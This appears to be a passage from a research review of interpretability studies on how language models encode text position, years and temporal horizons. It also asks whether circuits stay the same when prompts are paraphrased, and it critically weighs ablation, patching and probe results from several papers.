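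Pink and colleagues tested whether the position code depends on RoPE by switching RoPE off in the 8B model. They used ten sequences of 94,000 random tokens, fitted a direction on the first and tested it on the other nine. The position information in L8H11 became stronger. The direction was also similar to the one from the main experiments, with a cosine similarity of 0.69, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated. An untrained model with random weights had little position information with or without RoPE, so the model seems to learn the code during training.

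The researchers did not run the order task without RoPE, because switching it off changes the model's answers too much. The check therefore covers the stored code, but not whether L8H11 depends on RoPE to find a passage's original location at recall.

### Other models and longer lists

In smaller experiments, researchers found similar heads in two other model families. They used much shorter prompts, about 8,000 tokens, and removed the head's whole contribution at the two passages instead of just one direction.

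| Model | Head | Accuracy with the head | Accuracy without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B-v0.2 | L7H18 | 0.60 | 0.50 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | L14H0 | 0.65 | 0.60 |

For Qwen, accuracy was still well above chance after the removal, so other parts of that model must also contribute.

In another experiment, Llama 3.1 8B had to put four passages from *The Picture of Dorian Gray* in order. With 25,000 words of context, removing L8H11 lowered τ from 0.31 to 0.11, or from about 66% of pairs in the right order to 56%. With 500 words, τ fell from 0.63 to 0.54, or from about 82% to 77%. The model therefore depends much less on this head when the text is short. This matters for questions about "before" and "after" because their texts are often a single sentence.

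### Reciting a list in order

Remembering where a passage appeared is different from remembering what came after it. A person who can recite the alphabet may still need a moment to say whether P comes before M.

For reciting, transformers use induction heads, which attend to the word that followed the current word's earlier occurrence. Bajaj, Mistry and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal Dependencies in In-Context Learning*, measured this by giving models a list of N = 1,000 words twice in a row. A head's induction score is

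I = 1/(N − 1) · Σ a(i, i − N + 1), for i from N + 1 to 2N − 1,

where a(i, j) is the attention from position i to position j. Position i − N holds the first occurrence of the current word, so i − N + 1 holds the word that came next.

They then showed models examples of lists with their copies and asked them to copy lists of 14 letters. The table gives the probability that the model followed a letter with the one that came next in the original list.

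| Model | No heads removed | 50 induction heads removed | 50 random heads removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 0.98 | 0.28 | 0.90 |
| Qwen2.5 7B Instruct | 0.97 | 0.00 | 1.00 |
| Llama 3.1 8B (base) | 1.00 | 0.64 | 0.80 |
| Qwen2.5 7B (base) | 0.97 | 0.00 | 0.60 |

The contrast between induction heads and random heads is clear in the "Instruct" models, which have had extra training to follow instructions. It is weaker in the base version of Llama, where removing 25 random heads did slightly more damage than removing 25 induction heads. Removing 100 random heads also ruined the copying in both Instruct models (0.21 and 0.00), so the comparison is informative only for moderate numbers of heads.

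The same group had already found that induction heads help models tell similar sequences apart. In *Beyond Semantics* (Bajaj, Mistry and colleagues, 2025), a long prompt of random tokens contained five short sequences, such as B-A-H and C-A-F, that shared their middle item. When the prompt ended in "B A", the transformers usually gave "H" a higher probability than the other sequences' endings. Removing induction heads often spread the probability across several endings.

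An induction head could help a model recite a whole novel without recording how far into the book each passage is. Information about what follows passage A does not determine whether A comes before a passage B that is 20,000 words away. Still, one head might both perform induction and carry position. As the model processes a passage repeated in the question, an induction head would attend to the token after the matching one in the original, which is almost always still inside the passage. The attention figures for L8H11 are consistent with this behaviour but do not establish it. Removing ŵ does establish that the model needs position information in the head's output to judge order.

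### Order as an address

Models also represent the order of items in short lists and use it to look items up. *Representational Analysis of Binding in Language Models* (Dai, Heinzerling and Inui, 2024) studied prompts that list the contents of seven labelled boxes, such as coffee in Box Z and a stone in Box M, and end with an unfinished sentence about one of them, such as "Box Z contains the". It found that in the middle layers of Llama 2 7B, the first principal component of the activation at the box's name in the unfinished sentence increases with the box's position in the list.

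Moving the activation along this direction changed the answer. When the question was about the first box, one step tended to produce the contents of the second box ("stone"), two steps the contents of the third ("map"), and so on, although some steps skipped an item or repeated one. The model therefore seems to look up a box's contents by the box's place in the list.

An item's place in a list normally increases with its token position. Dai and colleagues separated the two by putting filler such as "I will find out that" in front of the list, which moves every token to a later position but leaves the first box first. The principal component correlated strongly with place in the list and hardly at all with token position, so it counts items rather than tokens. The experiments on L8H11 do not show what its code counts, because the numbers of tokens, sentences and passages all grow together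 in a long text.

In longer lists, this address becomes unreliable. *Mixing Mechanisms* (Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger, 2025) tested lists of 20 items like "Ann loves ale" by copying the final token's activation from one prompt into another. The prompts differed so that the answer revealed which signal the model was using. At the start and end of the list, place in the list determined the answer almost alone. In the middle, it determined only about 20% of answers, and many of the rest were items from nearby places. There the model relied more on two other signals: the word in the question, which leads to its partner, and a direct pointer to the answer. A formula combining all three signals predicted the model's output probabilities with a similarity of 0.95, where 1 is a perfect match, compared with 0.44 for place in the list alone. The same pattern appeared in nine models.

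A blurred position code would produce errors that land on neighbouring items, and these errors resemble the ones on nearby passages in the novel. But the two codes may be unrelated, since one works over a list of short clauses and the other over a whole book.

A code for an item's place in a list could also help a model interpret "The concert took place before the parade", since the meaning depends on which event the sentence names first. The binding experiments did not test this use, because they included no questions about which item came earlier.

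### When a story is told out of sequence

The position code in L8H11 represents a passage's position in the text, which can differ from its position in the story's chronology. Shuffling the novels scrambled the order of story events, but the models still ordered passages by their place in the text as accurately as before. Flashbacks also separate the two orders. If chapter 20 describes the detective's childhood, the code places it after the dinner in chapter 4, although the childhood came decades earlier.

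The code would still be a useful shortcut for most stories, but a model that relied on it too heavily would misdate flashbacks. Sakhawat and colleagues found that models fail most on flashbacks in which both the story and the list of events put the later event first, which would fit this explanation. However, they did not examine the models' internals, so the cause could be something else.

One way to find out would be to ask the model which passage in a story with flashbacks appears first in the text, and then which event happened first. Removing ŵ should lower accuracy on the first question. If the model uses position as a shortcut to answer the second, removing ŵ should lower its accuracy on events told in order and raise it on flashbacks. If it works out the chronology from words such as "before" and "after", removing ŵ should make little difference to its answers to the second question.

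## Do the parts that respond to time follow meaning or particular words?

Two studies bear on paraphrase because they looked inside language models while comparing ordinary time words with wording that only implies the time. Neither tests "before" and "after". One concerns facts that are true in a given year, such as who was president of South Korea in 2004, and the other concerns how far ahead a plan extends. A component that responds to "In 2004" may just be detecting digits, but if it also responds to "In the year the Summer Olympics were held in Athens", it may follow what the phrase means.

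### Heads for facts that change

Park, Yoon and colleagues (2025), in *Does Time Have Its Place?*, used prompts such as "In 1999, the president of South Korea was", where the right answer depends on the year. They built circuits for 1999, 2004 and 2009 in the chat models Llama 2 7B, Qwen1.5 7B and Phi-3 mini. The facts concerned two footballers' clubs, two countries' presidents, two companies' chief executives and two countries' defence budgets.

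Their score for a connection e between two components was

score(e) = log p(right answer, full model) − log p(right answer, model without e),

which they estimated from gradients. They kept connections that scored above 0.1. At that score, removing the connection lowers the probability of the right answer by about 10%, since exp(−0.1) ≈ 0.905.

Park and colleagues then built circuits for facts that don't change, such as the number of sides of a triangle, the colour of the inside of a fruit and the value of a Roman numeral. Most MLPs appeared in both kinds of circuit. But a few attention heads appeared in almost every circuit for changing facts and in none for unchanging facts. The researchers called these *temporal heads*. Llama 2 has two, 15.0 and 18.3 (head 0 in layer 15 and head 3 in layer 18). They attend strongly to the year and to the subject that follows it.

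The circuits only roughly reproduce the full model's behavior. Park and colleagues rated each one from 0 to 100 by how well it matched the full model's logit difference, and the Llama 2 circuits for changing facts averaged 55. The rating falls exponentially as the match gets worse, so 55 means a circuit reaches only about 40% of the full model's logit difference.

Two of the unchanging tasks involve numbers and one opens with "On the inside", so temporal heads do not respond to every number or every opening phrase. But none of these tasks opens with a year. A prompt such as "In 1999, the capital of France was", where the year makes no difference to the answer, would be a closer comparison. If the heads were also found for this prompt, they would be responding to years in general, whether or not the fact depends on the year.

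### Removing the temporal heads

Park and colleagues set the temporal heads' output to zero and measured the average probability of the right answer. They tested general knowledge with TriviaQA, a set of quiz questions, and scored the answers with F1, which measures how closely the words of an answer match the reference.

| Model | Heads removed | Year-specific facts | Unchanging facts | TriviaQA |
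|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 | 15.0, 18.3 | 29.7 → 25.6 | 61.8 → 61.7 | 55.4 → 54.9 |
| Qwen1.5 | 17.15 | 22.4 → 19.8 | 62.7 → 62.6 | 49.7 → 49.5 |
| Phi-3 mini | 10.13 | 35.4 → 26.0 | 59.8 → 60.6 | 46.8 → 46.2 |

The damage is mostly limited to year-specific facts, as one would expect of specialised heads. It is also modest, since Llama 2 and Qwen1.5 kept more than 85% of the probability they had given to the right answers. Other components must therefore contribute most of that probability or be able to take over from these heads.

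Phi-3's larger drop comes almost entirely from questions about defence budgets, where its score fell from 73.7 to 11.5. Its average over the other six categories fell only from 29.1 to 28.4. In Llama 2, nearly half of the total drop came from questions about the highest-grossing film of a year, and scores on sports facts hardly fell. A head that handled time in general should affect the categories more evenly, although scores in some categories may have started too low to fall much.

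A second intervention gives better evidence that a temporal head carries the year itself. Park and colleagues took a head's value vector from prompts about 2009, such as one about the president of South Korea, and added a multiple of it while the model processed prompts it had got wrong. Llama 2 then changed its answer for the president of Russia in 2009 from Vladimir Putin to Dmitry Medvedev. They tried this with every head, and head 18.3 succeeded most often. The same edit hardly worked in Phi-3.

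### A year described instead of named

To test whether the heads respond only to numerals, Park and colleagues replaced "In 2004" with "In the year the Summer Olympics were held in Athens", and "In 1999" with a phrase about that year's Champions League final, and then built new circuits.

The temporal heads reappeared, but their scores were lower and sometimes fell below the usual threshold of 0.1. The circuits also scored lower. Llama 2's circuits for presidents had scored 61 and 66 when years were written as numerals, and Park and colleagues give 40 as an example score when years were described instead. By their formula, that is a drop from a little over half of the full model's logit difference to about a tenth.

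Park and colleagues conclude that the heads encode "a temporal dimension beyond simple numerical representation". The descriptions contain no digits, so the result is evidence against the idea that the heads detect digits. It is weaker evidence that the heads represent the year. "In the year the Summer Olympics were held in Athens" still opens with "In", stands in the same place as "In 2004" and contains the word "year", so a head that responded to those cues would also reappear. If a score below 0.1 counts as a reappearance, it should also count in the circuits for unchanging facts, where the heads may have small scores too.

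The low scores also don't prove that the heads fail to follow meaning. A model can use the description only if it retrieves the fact that Athens hosted the Games in 2004. If it doesn't, even a head that followed meaning perfectly would have no year to pass on.

Park and colleagues did not ablate the heads on prompts with described years, so it is unknown whether the model's answers to those prompts depend on the heads. Patching could reveal more than ablation. An experimenter could take a head's output from the prompt about Athens and patch it into one about Sydney, which hosted the Summer Olympics in 2000. If the head carries the year, the model's answer should shift towards the president in 2004. Patching the same output into a prompt that begins "In 2000" would then show whether the head writes a described year in the same form as a numeral.

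### Plans with and without time words

Gupta and Shenk's *Time in the Residual Stream* (November 2026) goes further in removing time words. It asks how seven models, with 1.7 to 14 billion parameters, represent a *temporal horizon*, meaning how far ahead a sentence looks. Gupta and Shenk had another model write thousands of pairs of sentences in two styles:

| Wording | Short horizon | Long horizon |
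|---|---|---|
| explicit | The household should allocate funds to emergency savings this afternoon. | The household should allocate funds to emergency savings in five years. |
| implicit | The household is covering seasonal utility costs. | The household is developing a tax-optimized estate plan. |

In the explicit style, the two sentences differ only in a time phrase from a fixed list of thirteen. In the implicit style, the instructions banned a long list of time words, including "now", "soon", "day", "year", "brief" and "permanent", so a reader has to know roughly how long each activity takes. Some hints about time remained. One example in the instructions mentions "this month's" credit-card balance, and the table includes "seasonal", which is not on the banned list.

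The two styles use different sentences, not paraphrases of the same ones, and they express slightly different things. "In five years" specifies when the household should act, whereas "developing an estate plan" suggests how long the activity lasts. A component that responds to both would have to represent something broader than either, such as a general contrast between short and long.

Six of the seven models labelled explicit sentences as short or long more accurately than implicit ones. Gemma 2 2B, for example, labelled 87% of explicit and 70% of implicit sentences correctly. Pythia-12B was the exception, with 63% of explicit and 70% of implicit sentences correct, so its internal results for explicit sentences come from a model that could barely do the task.

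### Where the horizon becomes readable

Gupta and Shenk trained a linear probe at every layer to tell short-horizon sentences from long-horizon ones, using the residual stream at the last token. The best probes were right 98.8% to 99.5% of the time. Probes trained on shuffled labels, and projections onto random directions, stayed near 50%, so the residual stream's many dimensions alone do not explain the probes' accuracy.

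In every model, the explicit probe reached its best accuracy at an earlier layer than the implicit one. The explicit peaks were 4% to 33% of the way through the layers, and the implicit peaks were 31% to 58% of the way through. The gap was widest in Qwen3-14B, where the explicit peak was at 8% and the implicit peak at 53%. In Llama 3.1 8B, the two peaks were close together, at 28% and 31%.

Gupta and Shenk's explanation is that a time phrase appears in the text, while the length of an activity has to be inferred. That is plausible, and word order probably helps too, because half of the explicit sentences end with the time phrase, right beside the position the probe reads. The exact depths don't mean much, though, because the reported accuracy, averaged over all layers, is already about 97% to 99%, so the location of a peak depends on differences of a percentage point or two.

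High accuracy in both styles also doesn't mean the model represents them the same way, because each style had its own probes. An explicit probe could succeed by recognising thirteen phrases. Training a probe on explicit sentences and testing it on implicit ones would be a more direct check.

There is some evidence that the probes pick up more than a list of phrases. Gupta and Shenk took sentences that differed only in one of ten phrases, from "tomorrow" to "in five hundred years", and projected their average activations onto the direction the probes had found. The projections rose roughly in line with the logarithm of the number of days, with an average fit (R²) above 0.90 in every model. Six of the ten phrases, including "next week" and "in a century", were not on the list for the explicit sentences. So the direction extends to new time phrases, although a model could get much of this from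 the meanings of single words such as "week" and "century".

### Swapping one direction

To find out whether the model uses the horizon, Gupta and Shenk patched activations from long-horizon sentences into short-horizon ones, first replacing the whole residual stream at a layer and then only the part along one direction. For that direction, d̂, they took the average long-horizon activation minus the average short-horizon one and scaled the result to length 1. The patched activation is

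h_patched = h_short + (h_long · d̂ − h_short · d̂) d̂.

For example, if h_short = (1, 3), h_long = (5, 8) and d̂ = (1, 0), the result is (5, 3). The first coordinate, which lies along d̂, comes from the long-horizon sentence, and the second is unchanged.

If the single direction has nearly as much effect as the full patch, the horizon at that layer lies mostly along one line. In Pythia and Gemma, the direction's share of the full effect fell steadily with depth. The other models showed no common trend, and in Qwen3-8B the share rose with depth for explicit sentences.

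In Llama 3.1 8B, patching the direction had almost no effect. Gupta and Shenk measured effects by KL divergence, which summarises how much the probabilities of all possible next tokens change. The divergence was between 0.001 and 0.1 in the other models, but around a hundred-millionth or less in Llama. Llama may represent the horizon along a different direction, or the run may contain a scaling error. Gupta and Shenk can't yet tell which, and they leave Llama out of their argument about this ratio.

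KL divergence is also a limited measure in all seven models because it counts any change in the output. The single direction could change the next token without making the model plan for the longer term.

### Nearly the same circuit for both wordings

Gupta and Shenk patched each head and MLP, one at a time, from the long-horizon sentence into the short-horizon one. They counted a component as part of the circuit if patching it changed their measure of the output by at least 0.01. They then compared the explicit and implicit circuits by Jaccard overlap, which is the number of shared components divided by the number found in either circuit. The overlap was between 0.71 and 0.86 in six models and 0.38 in Pythia.

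In most models, the circuits contained the large majority of the MLPs but few of the heads. Qwen3-14B's explicit circuit, for instance, had 72% of the MLPs and 2.9% of the heads. Gupta and Shenk conclude that a core set of MLPs carries information about the horizon in both styles, and that the styles differ almost entirely in which heads they use.

Their percentages suggest that the heads are fairly stable too. For Qwen3-14B, they work out to about 29 of 40 MLPs and 46 of 1,600 heads in the explicit circuit, or 75 components. With an overlap of 0.86, at least 65 of these must also be in the implicit circuit. Even if all 29 MLPs are among them, at least 36 of the 46 heads recur. Gemma's overlap was 0.71, but only about 5 of its 26 MLPs were in the explicit circuit, so MLPs cannot be the main reason for the overlap.

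Pythia's low overlap is less striking given the sizes of its circuits. The explicit circuit was about twice as large as the implicit one, so the overlap could not have been much above 0.5 even if the explicit circuit had contained all of the implicit one.

Gupta and Shenk point out that the size of these circuits depends on the cut-off of 0.01. When they repeated the count with cut-offs from 0.001 to 0.15, the MLPs kept their larger share in every model except Gemma. They also warn that the MLP in layer 0 looks more important than it is, because patching it comes close to replacing the input.

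A greater difficulty is that the study has no circuit for a contrast unrelated to time. If a researcher swapped "the household" for "the ministry" and patched the components one by one, most of the MLPs might qualify again. The backbone would then be the part of the model that processes any change of wording, and its presence in both circuits would reveal little about time. (How much overlap two circuits should have by chance is a separate question.)

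### Encoding information and using it

A component *encodes* the horizon if a probe can read the horizon from the component's activation. The model *uses* that information if the model's output depends on it. For example, the curve of start years that Hanna and colleagues found in GPT-2 small is encoded but hardly used.

For each head, Gupta and Shenk measured encoding by how well a probe could read the horizon from the head's output, and use by how much patching or ablating the head changed the model's output. The table gives the rank correlations for explicit sentences, where 1 means two measures rank the heads identically and 0 means the rankings are unrelated. The last column counts the heads in the top ten for both encoding and patching.

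| Model | Encoding and patching | Encoding and ablation | Patching and ablation | Shared top-ten heads (explicit, implicit) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 0.20 | 0.14 | 0.56 | 1, 1 |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.31 | 0.22 | 0.46 | 0, 0 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.15 | 0.09 | 0.38 | 0, 0 |
| Qwen3-14B | 0.20 | 0.07 | 0.23 | 0, 2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.24 | 0.18 | 0.52 | 0, 0 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.04 | 0.22 | 0.66 | 0, 3 |
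| Pythia-12B | 0.09 | 0.19 | −0.12 | 0, 1 |

The heads that encode the horizon best are almost never the ones that most affect the output. Gupta and Shenk report this at every cut-off they tried in six of the models. In Pythia, however, the circuit largely matched the best-encoding heads at cut-offs below 0.005 and differed from them only above about 0.02.

The data show that how easily a probe can read the horizon from a head is a poor predictor of how much the head matters. They don't support Gupta and Shenk's stronger claim that the heads that encode the horizon are not the heads that use it, because nearly all the heads encode it. The median probe accuracy for a single head was between 93% and 98%, so a place in the top ten may reflect a lead of only a few points. Patching a head can change the output only if its activation differs between the two sentences, so the influential heads must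 also carry something that distinguishes the sentences. Finding no shared heads is about what chance would give, since two random sets of ten out of 1,600 heads would have 0.06 heads in common on average.

The two measures of use, patching and ablation, are not entirely reliable either. In Qwen3-14B, they agree with each other (0.23) barely more than patching agrees with the probes (0.20), and in Pythia they disagree. Redundant heads could explain this in the larger models.

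The same separation also appears outside the study of time. *Which Attention Heads are like the Human Head?* (2026) reports that removing a set of heads that respond to repetition made a model less accurate at its task but left its measured representation of concepts intact.

If a probe can easily read "before" or "after" from a head, that head is still only a candidate for the mechanism, because it could hold the word without affecting which event the model names.

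### A few heads or a backbone of MLPs?

Park and colleagues conclude that a few specialised attention heads process information about time. Gupta and Shenk conclude that MLPs do most of this processing, and that their evidence doesn't support the existence of specialised heads that both represent the horizon and control the output.

Much of this disagreement comes from how the two teams selected components. Both teams' circuits included most MLPs and few heads, except in Gupta and Shenk's results for Gemma. Park and colleagues then excluded every component that also appeared in circuits for unchanging facts, which removed the MLPs and left the heads. Gupta and Shenk made no such comparison, so they kept the MLPs. A shared MLP can still be essential for using a year, and the small drops after ablation suggest that a temporal head can be specific to years without being very important.

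The tasks differ too. A year selects one of several stored facts about a subject, so an attention head has a specific fact to retrieve and pass on. A time horizon need not select anything, and in a sentence about an estate plan, no single token states the horizon. The two studies also have no models in common. Their findings may still conflict, but determining whether they do would require applying both methods to the same prompts and models.

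Newer work on year-specific facts suggests that heads and MLPs do different parts of the job. Niwa, Kaneko and Inui (2026), in *Tracing How Language Models Integrate Temporal Anchors into Factual Recall*, gave four models with 7 to 8 billion parameters prompts such as "In 2010, Cristiano Ronaldo played for". By blocking attention to the year from different positions, they found two routes to the answer:

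- In the early and middle layers, the tokens of the subject attend to the year, so that the vector at "Ronaldo" becomes specific to 2010. Heads at the end of the prompt later read from this vector.
- From the middle layers onward, the final position attends to the year directly, and MLPs in the upper layers turn what it collects into a preference for the right team.

To test the second route, they took what the final position had collected from the year in one prompt and injected it into a prompt with a different year. This closed 37% to 49% of the gap in logit difference between the two prompts. When they held the final position's MLPs at their original values, the injection closed at most 1% of the gap. Attention brings the year to the end of the prompt, and the MLPs there convert it into an effect on the answer, much as in the circuit for later years in GPT-2 small. The two routes' contributions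 were roughly additive, and most questions involved both.

Niwa and colleagues also ablated the heads whose attention to the subject changed most when the year changed, removing what those heads read from the subject. This altered only 2% to 5% of the answers, fewer than the 8% to 12% for random heads of similar strength. Ablating the heads whose attention depended most on the relation, such as "played for", altered 52% to 67%. This was not a direct test of Park and colleagues' temporal heads, because Niwa and colleagues selected heads by a different rule and left intact what the heads read from the year itself. But a head whose attention varies with the year evidently does not always matter for year-specific answers.

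Counting whole MLPs may also hide specialised parts inside them. *Identifying Temporal Features within Transcoders for Time Sensitive Factual Recall* (Govindan, Pagnucco and Song, 2026) used transcoders, which are wider substitutes for MLPs that build each output from a few active features. It found 31 features in Gemma 2 2B, mostly in layers 4 to 7, that respond to any year. Suppressing them lowered the F1 score on questions about 2020 from 0.91 to below 0.4, while suppressing 31 random features lowered it to 0.74. An MLP with such features would appear in Park and colleagues' circuits for both changing and unchanging facts, so their method would discard it as shared.

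Some of the other features respond to a particular year and also to people, places and events from about that time. One in layer 7, for example, responds to 2020 and to language about the coronavirus pandemic. Govindan and colleagues checked such features against lists of names and events, and found that the features stayed inactive for other periods. These features clearly do more than detect digits, but they may respond to associated words more than to the date itself, since "2020" and "coronavirus" so often occur together. Such a feature could respond to a story about a pandemic in another year.

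### Moving the year to the end

A paraphrase can also keep the year as a numeral but move it. In "Which team did Cristiano Ronaldo play for in 2010?", the year comes after the name, so the vector at "Ronaldo" cannot contain it. This rules out the first of Niwa and colleagues' two routes, even though the question means the same as before. They tested only prompts that open with the year, and they note that this route depends on the year coming before the name.

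When Govindan and colleagues moved the year to the end of the question, suppressing the same 31 features lowered the F1 score for 2020 to about 0.32, close to the result with the year at the start. They had identified these features from activations at the year's own tokens, so it makes sense that the features matter wherever the year appears. Rewording a question can thus leave the parts of the model that process a time phrase in place while forcing the information to take a different path to the answer.

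## Does a circuit stay the same when its prompt is paraphrased?

A circuit can stay the same in three senses when someone rewords its prompt. It has the *same parts* if the same components and connections matter for both wordings. Its parts can also do the *same job* in both, such as copying the connective to the end of the prompt. Finally, it has *interchangeable activations* if a part's activation from one wording works just as well in the other.

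To test whether a head's activations for "before" and "prior to" are interchangeable, a researcher could patch each one into a sentence with "after". If both shift the model's answer equally far, they are interchangeable. Patching the "prior to" activation into a sentence with "before" is less informative, because an unchanged answer could also mean that the head doesn't matter.

Two circuits can share a part that does a different job in each. An attention head might carry the connective in sentences with "before" and the name of an event in sentences with "prior to", and it would appear in both circuits.

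Heads can also do the same job in two prompts without having interchangeable activations. "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" means the same if the opening names John first, and the right answer is Mary in both versions. But some of the heads that Wang and colleagues studied pass on where the repeated name first appears, which changes when the names are swapped. Patching these heads' output from one version into the other therefore steers later heads towards the wrong name.

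A prompt and its paraphrase can have interchangeable activations even if the model uses different components to process them. If different attention heads write the same information into the residual stream, patching the whole stream won't reveal the difference.

### How much overlap is a lot?

Most studies check whether two circuits have the same parts by Jaccard overlap, which is the number of connections in both circuits divided by the number in at least one. If two circuits have 200 connections each and share 150, the overlap is 150/250 = 0.6. That number is hard to interpret without knowing how much unrelated circuits would overlap by chance and how much two circuits for the same wording would overlap.

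*Query Circuits* (Wu and Barez, 2026) counts 32,491 connections in GPT-2 small. Two random sets of 200 connections would share about 200 × 200 / 32,491 ≈ 1.2 of them, an overlap of 0.003. Chance overlap is much larger for components because there are so few of them. GPT-2 small has 144 heads and 12 MLPs, so two random sets of 78 components would share 39 on average, an overlap of 39/117 = 0.33.

For the other comparison, researchers split the prompts for one wording into two halves, build a circuit from each half and compare the circuits. *Judge Circuits Explain Format-Induced Inconsistency in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Feldhus, Baeumel and colleagues, 2026) reports this comparison for five chat models that rate texts. The two circuits overlapped by 22% to 78%, depending on the model and the task, while random sets overlapped by less than 7%. An overlap of 60% between two wordings would therefore be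 a real drop if circuits from the same wording overlap by 78%, but surprisingly high if they overlap by 22%. The overlap within one wording also depends on the amount of data. The lowest figure rose from 22% to 47% when the researchers used 500 pairs of prompts instead of 145.

### Lining up prompts of different lengths

In "The concert took place before the parade", the seventh word is "parade". With "prior to" instead of "before", the seventh word is "the" and "parade" comes eighth. Comparing the two circuits position by position would therefore match the wrong words.

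Many methods avoid the problem by adding up a connection's scores over all positions. *Position-aware Automatic Circuit Discovery* (Haklay, Orgad and colleagues, 2025) shows two ways this can go wrong. A connection that scores +100 at one position and −100 at another gets a total of zero and drops out of the circuit. A connection with a small effect at many positions can also outrank one with a large effect at a single position. On the drink task in GPT-2 small, letting scores cancel changed 17% of the top 1% of connections, while using different samples of prompts changed about 4%.

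Their solution is to label stretches of each prompt by role. In a prompt about how long something lasted, "war" and "Black Plague" both get the label "subject", although they differ in length, and the method treats each labelled stretch (or span) as one position. The score of a connection between two spans is

score(e) = average over prompts of Σ score(e′),

where the sum runs over all the token-level connections e′ that link the two spans. On the task of choosing a later year, circuits that took account of position were about as faithful with far fewer connections. A language model could write and apply the labels about as well as people could, provided that it also knew which tokens mattered most to the model under study.

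The labels must come in the same order in every prompt. Replacing "before" with "prior to" keeps the order, since both fit the pattern "first event, connective, second event". "Before the parade, the concert took place" doesn't fit because the connective comes first. The converse, "The parade took place after the concert", fits only if the labels follow the order of mention, and then "first event" means the parade here but the concert in the "before" sentence. Labels such as "earlier event" and "later event" would keep their meaning, but their order would be reversed in the converse.

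### Rewording an instruction

Feldhus and colleagues tested paraphrases on two of their models, Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma-3-12B. The models rated from 1 to 5 how grammatical a sentence was, how similar two sentences were, or how well one statement followed from another. A light paraphrase changed only the instruction, for example by replacing a question about how acceptable a sentence is with "Rate the grammatical acceptability of this sentence". A heavier paraphrase reworded the instruction further and also renamed the labels in the prompt, such as "Sentence:" to "Input:".

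For Qwen on the task about what follows from what, the light rewording left a 74.9% overlap between the top 200 connections, against a split-half ceiling of 65% to 70%. The heavier rewording lowered the overlap to 52.4%. The table gives results for the top 100 connections, for which the paper also reports split-half figures for each task.

| Model and task | Two halves, same wording | Light rewording | Heavier rewording |
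|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, grammar | 75.6% | 67.6% | 50.0% |
| Qwen, similarity | 75.2% | 59.6% | 31.6% |
| Qwen, what follows | 61.7% | 74.0% | 48.2% |
| Gemma, grammar | 34.9% | 56.2% | 34.1% |
| Gemma, similarity | 77.2% | 59.4% | 45.6% |
| Gemma, what follows | 64.8% | 53.6% | 43.1% |

Feldhus and colleagues conclude that rewording the instruction changes the circuit about as much as drawing a new sample of data does. The table only partly supports this, since the overlap under light rewording is 8 to 18 points below the split-half figure in four of the six rows. The comparison probably also favours the paraphrases, because both wordings presumably used the same full set of sentences, while the two halves are different, smaller sets. That would explain how an overlap can exceed its "ceiling". A stricter test would build one wording's circuit from one half of the sentences and the other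 wording's from the other half.

Measured by overlap, the heavier rewording changed the circuit roughly as much as switching to a related task would. Circuits for different rating tasks overlap by 24% to 49%, and five of the six figures in the last column fall within that range. The researchers attribute the extra loss of overlap to the change in labels, but the question changed too, so the experiment can't separate the two causes. Components were more stable than connections, with an overlap of at least 45% in 35 of the 36 comparisons.

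Labels such as "Text:" and "Question:" would be just as easy to overlook in a study of "before" and "after". Testing the effect of "prior to" requires keeping the rest of the prompt the same.

### A circuit that outperforms its own model

In Wang and colleagues' account, the model solves the drink task with an algorithm that collects the names, discards the one that appears twice and outputs the one left. Nainani, Vaidyanathan and colleagues (2024), in *Adaptive Circuit Behavior and Generalization in Mechanistic Interpretability*, inserted "Mary was happy" before the final clause about John, so that both names appear twice. The algorithm should then fail, yet GPT-2 small still ranked "Mary" above "John" about 89% of the time. Another version also adds "Mary sat on a bench", so Mary's name appears three times.

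The researchers measured the logit difference between the right and the wrong name for the full model and for the original circuit alone. They then built an extended circuit for each new version.

| Prompt | Full model | Original circuit | Extended circuit |
|---|---|---|---|
| original | 3.48 | 3.12 | n/a |
| Mary named twice | 2.12 | 2.72 | 1.62 |
| Mary named three times | 1.23 | 3.17 | 0.97 |

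The original circuit did better than the model it was supposed to explain because of how researchers test circuits. They replace everything outside the circuit with averages. In the original circuit, only the second "John" feeds the heads that detect repeated names, so the test keeps the second "Mary" from reaching those heads. The second "Mary" is what makes the new prompts difficult, and it still reaches those heads in the full model.

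Restoring the missing inputs fixed most of the mismatch. The extended circuits kept all 26 components and all 110 connections of the original and added 10 connections for the second "Mary" and another 10 for the third. Their overlaps with the original circuit are 110/120 = 0.92 and 110/130 = 0.85. Each extended circuit recovered a little under 80% of the model's logit difference.

Starting from the old circuit and only adding to it guarantees complete reuse, so those overlaps are not strong evidence by themselves. But Nainani and colleagues also searched for important heads by path patching on the new prompts, and found the same ones. The heads mostly served the same functions, but the description of the algorithm was too narrow to cover what they can do.

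These prompts add information, so they aren't strict paraphrases, but they do show an effect of mention order. Both the model and the extended circuit did better when the correct name came first, and one early head, 2.2, responded mainly to whichever name came first.

### Why other studies find almost no overlap

*Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (2026) reports the opposite result for subject–verb agreement, where a model must choose a singular or plural verb. Circuits built separately for each prompt in GPT-2 small fell into two groups according to the sentence template, with substantial overlap within each group and almost none between them. The paper also found different circuits for different templates in the drink task and the later-year task. It suggests that a complete circuit for a task may be unattainable because the possible templates are unlimited.

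Random noise can't explain this pattern, because it would have lowered the overlap within each group too. Some of the disagreement comes from whether components or connections are counted. If a head starts to receive its input from a different earlier head, the head stays in the circuit but the connection is new, so connections are less stable than components. *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* (2026) found that the circuits for single prompts in the drink task formed families that followed the template, but some heads, such as 5.9, did the same job whichever name came first.

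A low overlap also doesn't prove that the model works differently, because several circuits can reproduce the same answer. Wu and Barez built circuits of 500 connections from one prompt in the drink task and from other prompts for the same task. All of these circuits shared 66 connections, whereas two random sets of 500 would share about 8. Sometimes a circuit built from another prompt reproduced the model's answer to the first prompt when the first prompt's own circuit did not. The search method seems to pick one of several workable circuits based on small differences in the scores.

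The other prompts in that experiment were different examples of the task, not rewordings of the same sentence. Wu and Barez did use paraphrases, which GPT-4o wrote for multiple-choice questions. They built ten circuits per question, one from the original and nine from paraphrases, and kept the one that best matched the model's answer to the original. With about 5,000 connections, this circuit matched the model as well as one with 200,000 connections built from the original alone. Picking the best of ten makes the result look somewhat better than it is, but hardly explains the fortyfold difference in size.

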